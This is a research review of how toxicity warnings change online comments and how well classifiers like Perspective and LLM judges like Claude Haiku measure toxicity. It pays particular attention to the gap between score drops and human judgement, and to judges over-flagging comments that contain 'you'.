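*Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to "Nudges"*, a follow-up by Lang, covers far more comments than the earlier study: 1.9 million that received a warning in January 2021, on the sites of 41 publishers. After the warning, 33% of users edited, 30% posted unchanged, 21% left and 16% reposted. Of those who edited, 58% produced a permissible comment. They made up 19% of everyone warned, almost the same as before.

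The share of people who left changed the most, rising from 12% to 21%. Lang credits the warnings with deterring trolls and people having a bad day. But the two figures come from different publishers, and Lang reports no control group, so the audiences may just have behaved differently.

On the original sites, the share of users who edited their comments and the share of comments that were successfully published both grew between May 2020 and January 2021. Lang concludes that users were learning. They may well have been, but the trend would look the same whether they were learning to be polite or learning what the system accepts. Lang says OpenWeb would need to study the edits further and survey users to understand what they intended.

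### Twitter asked people to read the edits

Twitter ran a similar test from February to April 2021 and published it in much more detail. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, divided 219,052 users at random into two equal groups. Each user had written a reply in English that scored above a fixed threshold on Twitter's own classifier, a version of BERT trained on labelled tweets. In one group, anyone about to send such a reply saw its text again and could send, edit or delete it. Users saw at most two of these prompts a day. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company paid for the study.

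People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and deleted 9%. They were most likely to revise or delete a reply the first time they saw the prompt, and increasingly ignored it after that. People who went on to trigger five or more prompts reacted to their first one much like people who triggered only one.

Katsaros and colleagues then compared the original and revised versions of 100 edited tweets. They judged 37% of the revisions less offensive, 60% equally offensive and 3% more offensive. About a quarter of the edits only disguised or shortened the offensive wording, and another quarter changed nothing of substance. The 37% figure may be too high, because it counts every edit that removed profanity or other attacking language, and the invented example of such an edit still calls somebody a moron.

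Twitter sent 1,500 edited tweets to paid annotators outside the company and got usable labels for 1,113. The annotators saw only the posted version of each reply and judged whether it was toxic by Perspective's public definition. By majority vote, 34% of the labelled replies were not toxic and 66% still were.

Two months before the experiment, annotators answered the same question about 1,929 unedited replies that met the conditions for a prompt, and called 95% of them toxic. Against this rough baseline, editing reduced the share that people found toxic by 29 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets contain different tweets. For privacy reasons, the annotators never saw the originals of the edited tweets, and the people who chose to edit may have written milder replies to begin with.

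Estimating the gap requires only one more number, the share of edited tweets that the classifier would still have flagged. It had flagged all of them before the edit. If it would still have flagged 71%, the share fell by 29 points, the same drop as in people's judgements, and there was no gap. If it would have flagged only 40%, the share fell by 60 points, about twice the drop in people's judgements. Twitter had the tweets and the classifier, but Katsaros and colleagues don't report the figure.

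It is still the best evidence from a live site about how readers see comments edited after a warning, and it shows that more of the improvement came from people deleting their replies than from editing them. Of every 100 prompted replies, people revised 22, and about 15 of those were still toxic. After allowing for the few that were harmless from the start, editing fixed about 6, while deleting removed 9.

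### Results that do not depend on scoring the edits

When a commenter deletes a reply, the classifier's score can't differ from human judgement, because there is no edited text to score. Twitter's other outcomes depend on the classifier to different degrees.

| Outcome | No prompts | Prompts | What the classifier had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies sent, per user | 6.20 | 5.80 | All replies, including edited ones |
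| Users who wrote a fifth reply that qualified for a prompt | 9,450 | 8,232 | First drafts, before any edit |
| Offensive share of the replies that prompted tweets received | 3.1% | 2.9% | Text by people outside the experiment |
| Tweets deleted after posting, per user | 17.96 | 18.02 | Nothing |

Katsaros and colleagues' main result is the 6.4% fall in the first row. The gap between scores and human judgement could distort this result more than the others, because an edited reply that dropped below the threshold counted as inoffensive even if readers still found it offensive.

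The second row is safer evidence because the classifier judged people's drafts before they had revised anything. People in the prompted group were 13% less likely to write a fifth reply that qualified. But someone who has seen four prompts may have a good idea of which words cause them, and avoiding those words from the start would also make such a reply less likely. We therefore can't fully tell from this result whether people changed their manner or only their vocabulary.

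The people who wrote the replies in the third row weren't prompted, so they had no reason to write for the classifier. Fewer offensive replies from them would suggest that the conversations had become calmer. But the difference is small (p = 0.02), and the groups' tweets weren't strictly comparable, because the prompted group had deleted some of theirs. If people tended to delete the tweets most likely to start a fight, the remaining ones would attract fewer insults even if nobody had improved their wording.

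The researchers also expected people to regret fewer tweets and therefore delete fewer after posting. They found no such change in deletions, the only measure in the table that didn't need a classifier. The total number of replies did not change significantly either, so the prompts don't seem to have kept people from replying.

Other companies often combine outcomes that should be reported separately. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, says that 36% of users who saw its "Kindness Reminder" edited or withheld their comment, and that the feature contributed to a 15% fall in violations of its guidelines. The 36% could be mostly edits or mostly withheld comments. Withholding a comment removes it, but some versions of the reminder suggest an AI-generated rewrite, and accepting one is close to what RECAST's users did. Readers did not prefer the comments those users produced.

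### A warning means different things to different writers

Twitter designed its prompt for people in a "hot state", who write in anger and might regret it. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) explored how people who post abuse for other reasons might react. Its 18 workshop participants included content moderators, experts on online hate and people who had sent toxic messages they later regretted. They designed an imaginary phone keyboard that would respond to toxic text as someone typed it.

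They described writers ranging from people who don't realise that their words are hurtful to determined people who often act in organised groups. Between these extremes, some lash out because somebody has upset them, and others enjoy the excitement or are showing off to an audience.

The gap between toxicity scores and human judgement should differ among these writers even if they all see the same warning. Someone who didn't know that a phrase was offensive can remove it without losing anything they wanted to say, so the score and readers' toxicity ratings should fall together. Someone who is angry may need only a pause, which any message would provide. A determined writer wants to keep the hostility and still get the comment published, so this writer's edits are the most likely to lower the score without lowering the ratings. An average over all of them, such as OpenWeb's 54%, could stay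 the same while the mix of writers changed.

A visible score could encourage people who are showing off to write more toxic comments. A moderator in the workshops imagined such a person taking a high score as validation, because "the machine knows I'm being hateful". Others expected people to compete for the highest percentage and share screenshots. The warning would then have made comments worse, though there might be no measurement gap, because both the score and human-rated toxicity would rise.

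Warner and colleagues therefore suggest showing a simple label instead of a percentage, and perhaps calling a message "inappropriate" rather than "toxic". But people whose harmless speech the classifier flags would also learn less about why. If a site uses the same classifier for warnings and moderation, a detailed score also lets writers check in advance what will pass.

If the recipient knows that the sender saw a warning and sent the message anyway, the message looks more deliberate. Readers might therefore judge an unedited comment more harshly on a site with warnings than on one without. Comparing the texts would not reveal this difference, because the wording and the toxicity score would be the same.

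These are the predictions of 18 people, and Warner and colleagues did not test the keyboard on anyone. OpenWeb's examples do include several of the predicted kinds of writer, such as one who removed a single vulgar word and one who told the site to take its censorship and "stuff it".

### Other field experiments

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) is a useful comparison because it reports both automatic and human decisions. It tested a Reddit feature that checks a draft against a community's own rules, such as one requiring every title to end with a question mark. The feature shows a message or blocks the post until the writer fixes it. The researchers randomly assigned 97,616 users in 33 communities to have the feature or not.

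Automatic removals fell by 34.9% among users with the feature, but reports from other users fell by only 9.4%, and manual removals by moderators did not change significantly. The much larger fall in automatic removals is what one would expect if people had learned to word their posts to avoid them.

That reading is probably too harsh. The automatic rules and the moderators checked for different faults, and there is no reason to expect a feature that catches missing question marks to reduce the faults that need a person's judgement. Readers also gave the posts 36.1% more upvotes and 28.6% more comments, which suggests that they liked them better. The study concerns posting rules, not toxicity, but it shows how misleading OpenWeb's approval rate could be if most approvals were automatic.

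Writers can adapt to a classifier only if they get feedback from it. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, cite an earlier study of Facebook in which people whose comments were removed with a notice became less likely to post similar ones. When Facebook hid comments without telling anyone, the commenters' behaviour did not change significantly. Wright and colleagues' prediction that people will adapt their language to filters therefore seems more plausible for sites that notify or warn users than for sites that filter silently.

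In their own two trials, with 100,000 Nextdoor users each, Grüning and Katsaros instead hid offensive content from the test group to see whether those people would then behave differently. In the second trial, Nextdoor hid posts that Perspective scored at 0.70 or higher, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. The test group still wrote as many offensive posts and comments as the control group. Seeing less abuse apparently doesn't make people write less of it, at least within two months, so warnings can't be expected to reduce abuse further by making the feed calmer.

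Talking to the writer is a more ambitious approach. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to chat with a bot after one of their comments had been removed and Perspective had scored it as toxic. Seven large communities took part, and 893 people agreed. Some went into a control group that the bot never messaged, while the rest talked to versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 that told stories, explained the community's norms or encouraged reflection.

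The first bots asked people why they had written the removed comment. Of their conversations, 29% included hostility and 12% included some self-reflection. Later bots asked more generally about behaviour online, and hostility fell to 11% of conversations while self-reflection rose to 34%. Some people thanked the bot or promised to do better.

Foote and colleagues found that, over the four weeks after the removal, no version of the bot had a significant effect on participants' average Perspective scores, the share of their comments scoring at least 0.5, or whether moderators removed another of their comments. In the second wave, they also found no significant effect on whether Reddit suspended the account. Because the classifier and the human decisions agreed, a flawed score is unlikely to have hidden a large improvement.

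Twitter's prompts reduced offensive replies by about 6%, and measuring that effect precisely took more than 200,000 users. Foote and colleagues had 893 people spread over two control groups and five kinds of bot, so they had little chance of detecting an effect of that size.

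## Do language models used as toxicity judges close the gap?

Many of the studies so far relied on Perspective, which closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. It says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen, and it offers no direct help with switching to another tool. The obvious replacements are LLM judges and open classifiers such as Detoxify.

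Classifiers of Perspective's generation rely heavily on vocabulary, so replacing one word can lower a comment's score without changing its message. A language model that considers the whole sentence should be less affected by such edits, and there is some evidence that it is. But changing one word can alter an LLM's judgement too. When researchers changed "you" to "they" in harmless comments, two recent models stopped flagging many of them.

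### What replaces Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study Perspective. In 140 of them, researchers used it as the measuring instrument to study online discussions, filter training text or evaluate language models. So that Perspective can still be studied after it shuts down, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts. Researchers will be able to compare a new judge with Perspective on those texts, but they will not be able to edit a text and see how Perspective's score changes. Measuring Perspective's measurement gap will therefore require edited texts that were scored before the shutdown.

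Discourse, which makes forum software, had a Perspective plugin that could warn authors and flag posts for moderators. When users asked on its support forum what to do after the shutdown, the advice was to use a language model. Discourse had also tried Detoxify, which it said worked well on sites with zero tolerance for toxicity, such as those run by brands, but flagged too much in more lenient communities.

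With an LLM judge, a site can write its own definition of toxicity into the prompt, the instructions that accompany each text. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the prompt therefore chooses the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its model. Similarly, the model behind OpenAI's moderation service can change while its name stays the same. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same prompt and the same model.

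### Where language models judge better

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that they rely too much on words for identity groups. They often flagged texts because of these words and had trouble with hostile texts that lacked them. All the services struggled with implicit hate, and Perspective and Microsoft's service did worst. Careful rewording can make open hostility implicit, so a judge that recognises implicit hostility should have a smaller gap.

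LLM judges' ratings often match people's fairly well. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, used LLM judges because Perspective estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Ratings from an OpenAI model had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, and those from a small Gemma model 0.72. GPT-4 did about as well on the detoxified sentences described earlier, where the correlation for a classifier's confidence was only 0.39.

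Older classifiers can still outperform LLMs when trained on suitable data. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), BERT-type models trained for the task recognised toxicity slightly better than LLMs, although Perspective was no better than chance. On news comments, Detoxify agreed with people more than any of the seven LLMs that Yue and Vance tested. Its kappa was 0.50 when it flagged as many comments as people did, while the LLMs' kappas ranged from 0.21 to 0.33. The comparison somewhat favours Detoxify, because Jigsaw released both Detoxify's training data and the test comments.

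Slurs that a community has reclaimed are a harder test, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared Perspective with eight LLM-based systems on 300 posts, each judged by at least five members of the community concerned. Perspective was among the worst at recognising reclaimed uses, but the others also did poorly, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after Chance and Chang gave them explicit definitions. Most of these models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

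### A judge that reacts to "you"

Yue and Vance tested more recent models on far more comments, the same 1.25 million news comments they had used to measure Detoxify's error rates. The LLMs were Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open models. Haiku and one open model, Qwen, labelled all the comments, and the others labelled a sample of about 60,000. All seven models answered the same question as the human raters, with the same four options.

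Haiku called 22% of the comments toxic, about three times as many as people did. If a site replaced its human raters with Haiku, its comments would suddenly appear much more toxic even if they hadn't changed.

Many of the extra flags were on comments that address somebody. Among comments that people called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. Sonnet flagged 17% and 52%. The single human raters described earlier flagged 6% and 10%.

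Among comments that no rater had called toxic or marked as an insult, a threat or anything similar, Yue and Vance found that Haiku flagged 8% of those without a second-person word and 43% of those with four or more. The pattern also holds among comments of similar length. Comments with more second-person words could be ruder in ways the raters missed, but in one case Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, and not toxic when "they" replaced "you".

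Some of their other examples are less convincing. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but many readers would take it as an insult. Most comments had only four raters, so some unanimous verdicts will be accidental, and Haiku is probably right about some of the comments where it disagrees with the raters. But missed insults could explain the whole pattern only if raters missed them far more often when they contained "you", which seems unlikely.

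### Changing "you" to "they"

Yue and Vance replaced second-person pronouns with third-person ones by a fixed rule to test whether the pronouns themselves cause the flags. The Claude models then labeled the original and edited versions together, in shuffled order. In the table, "clearly non-toxic" means that fewer than 20% of raters had called the original toxic, and "deep replies" are at least two levels below the comment that started the thread.

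| Comments | Edit | Flagged by Haiku, before and after | Flagged by Sonnet, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly non-toxic deep replies | "you" to "they" | 28.4%, 19.5% | 33.6%, 21.9% |
| Clearly non-toxic opening comments | "you" to "they" | 22.7%, 19.9% | 21.9%, 18.1% |
| Comments that people call toxic | "you" to "they" | 74.0%, 65.1% | 78.8%, 70.2% |
| Clearly non-toxic deep replies without "you" | "they" to "you" | 9.8%, 14.6% | 13.8%, 20.1% |

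The fixed rule produces some clumsy sentences, such as "I bet them're wrong", and the models could have been reacting to those. Yue and Vance therefore had Sonnet paraphrase each comment twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person, without changing the tone. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the deep replies in the "you" version and 18.1% in the third-person version, almost the same difference as with the fixed rule.

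Changing "they" to "you" affects the newer judges, Haiku and Sonnet, more than older classifiers. The edit raised Haiku's flag rate by 4.8 percentage points and Sonnet's by 6.3. It changed the rates of seven older classifiers, each at two thresholds, by between −0.6 and +2.7 points. Some of the older classifiers flag hardly any of these comments, which partly explains the smaller changes.

Second-person pronouns explain only part of why Haiku flags so many comments that address somebody. Haiku flags non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words 39 points more often than comments with no second-person words. Replacing those words lowered its flag rate by 12 points, less than a third of the difference. The rest presumably comes from what tends to accompany the pronouns, such as questions and disagreement.

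### Nobody rated the edited comments

Yue and Vance compared the models' labels for the edited comments with people's ratings of the originals. They did not ask people to rate the edited comments, so the experiment shows how editing changed the models' labels but not how it affected readers' opinions.

For clearly non-toxic comments, this matters little, because human-rated toxicity was already too low to fall much. Suppose a new group of raters would call 3% of the deep replies toxic. Even if the edit made all of them harmless, human-rated toxicity would fall by only 3 points. Haiku's flag rate fell by 8.9 points, so the measurement gap would be at least 5.9 points. The gap would be 8.9 points if the edit made no difference to readers, and larger if some of them disliked being talked about as "they".

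When Yue and Vance rewrote every comment with a second-person word in their 60,000-comment sample, the share of toxic comments that Haiku flagged fell from 65.0% to 60.7%, and Sonnet's share fell from 74.6% to 71.0%. The edits could have made these comments less toxic to people too. Many people would mind an insult less if it were about somebody else, and the raters were asked whether the comment would make "you" leave the discussion. If people's ratings fell by as much as the models' flags, there was no gap between the models and human judgement.

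Non-toxic comments matter for author warnings too, because a site using a judge as strict as Haiku would mostly warn people about harmless comments. By the error rates that Yue and Vance report, about 78 of every 100 comments Haiku flags are ones that people call non-toxic. The site could then record many successful edits by people who had written nothing offensive and had only removed a "you".

### Tests with other edits

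Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found a similar weakness in LLM judges of chatbot safety. They took answers to 576 risky requests and made a copy of each that began with an apology for being unable to respond, leaving the rest unchanged. Eleven LLM judges then compared each answer with its copy and picked the safer one or called a tie. A score of 100 means the judge always chose the version with the apology, and 0 means it had no preference. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 and GPT-4o scored 83. Command R Plus scored −2, close to the ideal of 0, while the smaller Command R scored −49 because it usually preferred the version without the apology.

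The effect was much smaller when the two answers came from different models and had different content. In that case, adding the apology to all of one model's answers moved its win rate by at most 15 points. A judge's agreement with people poorly predicted whether the apology would affect its verdicts. Combining several judges in a panel reduced the effect, but even the best panel was sensitive to the apology.

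Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not have people rate the altered answers either. They assumed that the apology made no difference to safety, which is reasonable when the same harmful content follows it word for word. The assumption would be harder to defend for rude comments, since an apology can make them less offensive.

In Park's study, people, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all judged the edited text. Like people, both models chose broad rewrites over narrow ones overall. But people chose narrow rewrites much more often for strongly worded texts than for mild ones, and the models' choices didn't reflect this difference. Because the judges compared two rewrites with each other, the study doesn't show whether the models overstate how much a rewrite improves on its original. No published study appears to have had both people and an LLM judge rate comments before and after someone edited them to lower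 that judge's toxicity score.

### Why good agreement is not enough

Before adopting an LLM judge, a careful team will compare its labels with a few hundred human ones and calculate kappa. Yue and Vance use a small example to show how much this check can miss. Each level of the threads, from opening comments to the sixth level of replies, has the same number of comments, and people call 10% of the comments at each level toxic. A judge catches 80% of the toxic comments. It also wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic opening comments, and this rate rises by one percentage point with each level of replies, for an average of 8%.

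Out of 1,000 comments, the judge agrees with people on 80 toxic and 828 non-toxic ones, or 90.8%. It flags 152 comments and people flag 100, so they would agree on 77.84% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.908 − 0.7784) / (1 − 0.7784), or 0.58, which is higher than the 0.43 a single human rater reaches on the real comments. But toxicity rises by 0.9 percentage points with each level of replies when measured by the judge's labels, an increase that doesn't appear in people's ratings.

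Kappa depends on how many errors a judge makes, regardless of which comments they fall on. Suppose all 72 of the judge's wrong flags depend on the word "you", and a program replaces every "you" without changing how toxic people find the comments. The judge now flags 80 comments instead of 152, so toxicity seems to have fallen by almost half. A judge whose 72 wrong flags didn't depend on pronouns would have the same kappa and no measurement gap.

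The judge would look even better if it were checked again on the edited comments. Its kappa rises from 0.58 to 0.88 because the edits removed its false positives. The apparent improvement comes entirely from comments the judge had wrongly flagged as toxic, and only a comparison of people's ratings before and after the edit would reveal this.

The real comments show a pattern similar to the reply example. Among comments that people call non-toxic, 23% of opening comments contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of replies at the sixth level or deeper. Toxicity rises by 0.93 points per level in Haiku's labels but falls by 0.12 in people's ratings. Changing "you" to "they" removes about two-thirds of this false rise.

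### Thresholds, prompts and open models

The size of the problem depends on how the judge is used. Yue and Vance also asked the Claude models to rate each comment from 0 to 100, then counted the highest-rated comments as toxic, matching the number that people had labelled toxic. For the open models, they did the same with the probability of a toxic answer. The last column of the table shows how much faster toxicity rises with each level of replies under the judge's labels than under people's.

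| Judge | Comments flagged | Kappa | Wrong flags with four or more "you" words, relative to none | False rise per level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, own verdict | 22.3% | 0.24 | 4.1 times | 1.19 |
| Haiku, 0–100 rating | 7.5% | 0.31 | 5.1 times | 0.39 |
| Sonnet, own verdict | 27.1% | 0.23 | 3.1 times | 1.40 |
| Sonnet, 0–100 rating | 7.5% | 0.33 | 4.3 times | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 0.30 | 5.0 times | 0.26 |
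| Granite 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 0.30 | 3.3 times | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.5% | 0.26 | 3.6 times | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 7.5% | 0.24 | 4.0 times | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 0.21 | 3.3 times | 0.19 |
| Detoxify | 7.6% | 0.50 | 3.2 times | 0.13 |

Detoxify's row covers all 1.25 million comments, and the others cover the sample. The Claude models' false rise is about two-thirds smaller with the 0–100 ratings. Most of Sonnet's reduction comes from flagging fewer comments, while most of Haiku's comes from the new question, which changed both the answer format and the definition of toxicity. Even when Haiku's ratings flag 20% of comments, nearly as many as its own verdict, the false rise is only 0.51 points. The open models have a smaller false rise than either Claude rating, and Gemma's is indistinguishable from zero. But every judge in the table wrongly flags comments with many second-person words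 at least three times as often as comments with none. At the same ratio, a judge that flags fewer comments overall makes fewer wrong flags, so removing the pronouns should produce a smaller gap in percentage points.

Among the ratings from LLMs that flag as many comments as people do, the two from Claude have the highest kappa but also the largest false rise. A team that chose its judge by kappa alone would choose one of them.

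Yue and Vance tried four changes to Haiku's setup, and each made the false rise larger. Adding an instruction that addressing someone directly is not toxic by itself increased it by 0.26 points per level, and letting the model reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83. Eight examples with human labels raised kappa slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27, but increased the false rise by 0.29. Second-person words did not account for all of this, so some of these changes seem to have introduced other errors. Giving Haiku the comment that each reply answered might have shown it that "you" was part of an ordinary exchange, but this also increased the false rise.

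Asking the model a different question can help. For four collections of posts from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, Yue and Vance asked Haiku about whichever of hate speech, abuse or personal attacks the human raters had looked for. It wrongly flagged posts with "you" only 3 to 8 points more often than posts without it, compared with 17 points on the news comments. In conversations between people and chatbots, where "you" is very common, the presence of the word made no difference. Claude models were the only commercial LLMs in the study, so judges based on GPT or Gemini may behave differently.

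Chance and Chang also found that definitions in the prompt had mixed results, improving the judgements of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsening those of Llama 3 and another open model. ShieldGemma, a Google model built for moderation, improved a lot when its instructions allowed reclaimed language. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to a general drop in the scores, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that the model may also have separated the two slightly better.

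A judge's error can be corrected once it has been identified. Haiku's false rise disappeared when Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words. The standard correction for a judge's error rates would have enlarged the rise from 0.93 points per level to 2.02. It divides the trend by 0.46, the difference between the share of toxic comments that the judge flags (0.65) and the share of non-toxic comments that it flags (0.19). That restores a real trend when random mistakes have weakened it, but here the mistakes had created the trend.

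Counting pronouns corrects only the error that Yue and Vance already knew about. To catch the others, a platform needs people to rate a random sample of comments before and after editing.

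## When does the gap matter for moderation, and how can a platform measure it?

Paying people to rate the original and edited versions of hundreds of comments is worthwhile only if the results would change what the platform does, which depends on how it uses the score. The same scoring error can lead to an insult being published, a delay in a moderator's review, or only an inaccurate statistic.

An example with assumed numbers helps to compare the uses. A classifier flagged 1,000 comments, and their writers then edited them all. It now flags only 24, but people call 300 of the edited comments toxic, including 20 of the 24. The classifier therefore misses 280 toxic comments and flags 4 harmless ones. The 24 matches the rate for edits made with RECAST. The 300 is a low guess, since Twitter's annotators called about two-thirds of edited tweets toxic.

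### Five uses of a score

If a site rejects comments automatically, writers can learn something about the score from every rejection, and they have a reason to try again. In the example, the site publishes 976 of the edited comments, and 29% of those are toxic. The toxic comments mainly harm the people they attack, and an appeals process doesn't help those people. According to Jigsaw, the gaming platform FACEIT used Perspective's scores to issue warnings and bans, and a human moderator decided appeals. An appeal can restore a harmless comment, but appeals don't catch insults that the filter let through, because the people who wrote them have no reason to appeal.

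On most sites, though, the 280 would be a small part of what the filter misses. At a threshold of 0.6, Detoxify flags 38 of every 1,000 news comments and misses 50 toxic ones. If a quarter of flagged comments get edited, 1,000 edited comments come from about 105,000 comments, of which Detoxify misses about 5,300 toxic ones that passed without editing. The 280 add about 5% to that. Deliberate evasion would account for a larger share on a site where regular abusers had learned what passes, but their comments would score low from the first draft and never count as edited.

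When the score only sets the order in which moderators read comments, writers see the moderator's decision but not their place in the queue, so they get little feedback on how to lower their scores. If moderators eventually read everything, a wrong score only delays review. Suppose they can read only 100 of the edited comments and start with the highest scores. They read the 24 flagged comments and then 76 unflagged ones. If the scores of the unflagged comments are unrelated to toxicity, the moderators find about 42 of the 300 toxic comments, compared with 30 if they had picked 100 at random.

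The gap matters more when a low score lets a comment skip human review, because staff who read fewer comments rely more on low scores being right. Jigsaw reports that The New York Times used Perspective to approve the comments most likely to pass a manual review, and that Cofina, a Portuguese media company, reduced its need for human moderation by 60%.

An author warning shows the classifier's verdict directly to the writer. If the writer can post anyway, a mistaken warning irritates the writer somewhat, and a toxic edit that passes does no more harm than the original would have done without a warning. But the site would overcount successful edits, recording 97.6% in the example when people would put the figure at 70%.

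A site could also use the scores to rank comments. The directory civictech.guide lists helping readers find relevant comments as one of Perspective's purposes, and a site could do that by showing low-scoring comments first. Writers would struggle to infer their scores from a ranking, because a comment's position also depends on the scores of other comments. But a ranking has no threshold, so even small differences in score affect the order, and the comments at the top get the most readers. If comments that passed in the example filled the first 50 places, about 14 of them would be toxic.

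The gap matters most when a platform reports success to the public or a regulator, because the report makes a claim about how much toxicity fell. Suppose people had called 950 of the 1,000 originals toxic, the same share as Twitter's annotators found in unedited replies. The share the classifier labelled toxic fell by 97.6 percentage points, from 100% to 2.4%, but the share people judged toxic would have fallen by only 65 points, from 95% to 30%. A report based on the classifier would overstate the improvement by 32.6 points, and the platform might then keep a weak feature or cut its moderation staff.

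### People who have to edit harmless comments

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a test of Perspective in which the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, and the same sentence with "French man" in place of "Black woman" scored 3%. A score of 32% would not trigger a warning at the usual thresholds, but adding mild criticism to the first sentence is more likely to push it over a threshold than adding the same criticism to the second. If a platform ranked comments by score, the first sentence would appear below the second even without the criticism, and its writer would get no notice and have no decision to appeal.

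A writer could probably lower the first score by deleting "As a Black woman". No reader would find the comment less toxic, so the entire drop would be a gap between the score and human judgement. Readers would also no longer know that the person agreeing was a Black woman, yet the site's figures would show an improvement.

Other groups have the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, and rated German text as more toxic than comparable non-German text. Scores that are too low also harm people. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, which leaves Hindi speakers with less protection.

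Each undeserved warning is minor, but they add up. With a threshold of 0.6, Detoxify wrongly flags about 1.2% of harmless news comments, so someone who posts 500 of them would get 6 undeserved warnings. If the rate were twice as high for a particular dialect, its speakers would get 12 and would do twice as much rewriting to say equally harmless things. A site-wide average would not show this difference.

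### Grading with a different tool

In the example, 976 edited comments pass because the classifier scores them as non-toxic. Running it on them again therefore can't show how many are toxic, but researchers have often checked their results in a similar way.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers and describe a loop in how researchers used Perspective. Researchers labelled training data with Perspective's scores, then tested the resulting models against Perspective's output or against benchmarks it had labelled. They also used Perspective to grade language models built with the same labels. A model that had learned Perspective's errors would do well on such a test, because the test contained the same errors. The review found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

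Hartmann and colleagues don't count how many studies completed the loop, and they acknowledge that this part of their argument rests partly on qualitative evidence. One of their examples, DExperts, fits only loosely because its developers trained it on labels from human raters. But those labels came from Jigsaw's data, so Perspective was still not an independent measure of its toxicity.

A second classifier is an easy first check, but only human ratings can settle whether the edits made the text less toxic. If the edits lower the second classifier's scores much less than the scores the writers saw, the improvement is probably overstated. If both fall equally far, that is only weak evidence of a real improvement, because many classifiers were trained on the same Jigsaw comments and make the same mistakes.

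The grading tool also has to stay the same throughout. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. In their table, the number of openings labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. This is the fall mentioned earlier, and it works out to 46%, slightly less than the 49% they report.

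Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 of the 37 changed rank as a result. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. A platform that introduced author warnings shortly before such an update could easily have credited the warnings with the fall in scores.

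Their remedy is to rescore a fixed control set of texts with each new set of results. If the control scores have changed, all the older results need rescoring too. This works only while Perspective is available. A site that is replacing Perspective mid-trial should score both old and new comments with the replacement, and save Perspective's scores for both before 31 December.

### An audit of edited comments

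To measure the gap, a platform first has to keep both versions of each edited comment, with their scores, the dates and the classifier version. This raises a privacy problem, since people may not expect a site to store a draft they chose to change. For this reason, Twitter did not show the originals to its outside annotators. A platform could ask users for permission, or have its own moderators rate the comments.

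The next step is to sample comments from every score level. Most edited comments will have low scores, so a simple random sample would contain few with higher scores. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, recommend sampling a larger share of the comments at rare levels. The analysis then has to weight each sampled comment by the number of comments it represents. If the sample includes one in fifty comments from one level and one in five from another, each comment from the first level counts ten times as much as each from the second.

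The sample should also include unedited comments with the same scores as the edited ones. Suppose people judge 5% of unedited comments scored 0.2 to be toxic, but 29% of edited comments with that score. The same score then indicates a higher chance of toxicity after editing, and recalibrating it on unedited comments will not help.

Wu and Resnick explain that the link between score and judgement can change when two kinds of text get the same score but people judge them differently, and one kind becomes more common. Harmless remarks and reworded insults are two such kinds. Wu and Resnick used crowdworkers' labels from August 2021 to convert Perspective's scores into estimates for 2022, and put the share of toxic comments on news topics at 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. Their method needs some stable link between scores and judgement, which is more plausible for comments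 from one year to the next than for comments before and after a warning.

Raters should not know a comment's score or whether anyone has edited it. The same pool of people should judge originals and edits, mixed in random order. No one should see both versions of a comment, though RECAST's raters did. Every rater should answer the same question and see the same amount of the thread. Several ratings per comment are better than one because raters often disagree.

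The platform then takes the drop in the share of comments that the classifier flags and subtracts the drop in the share that people call toxic.

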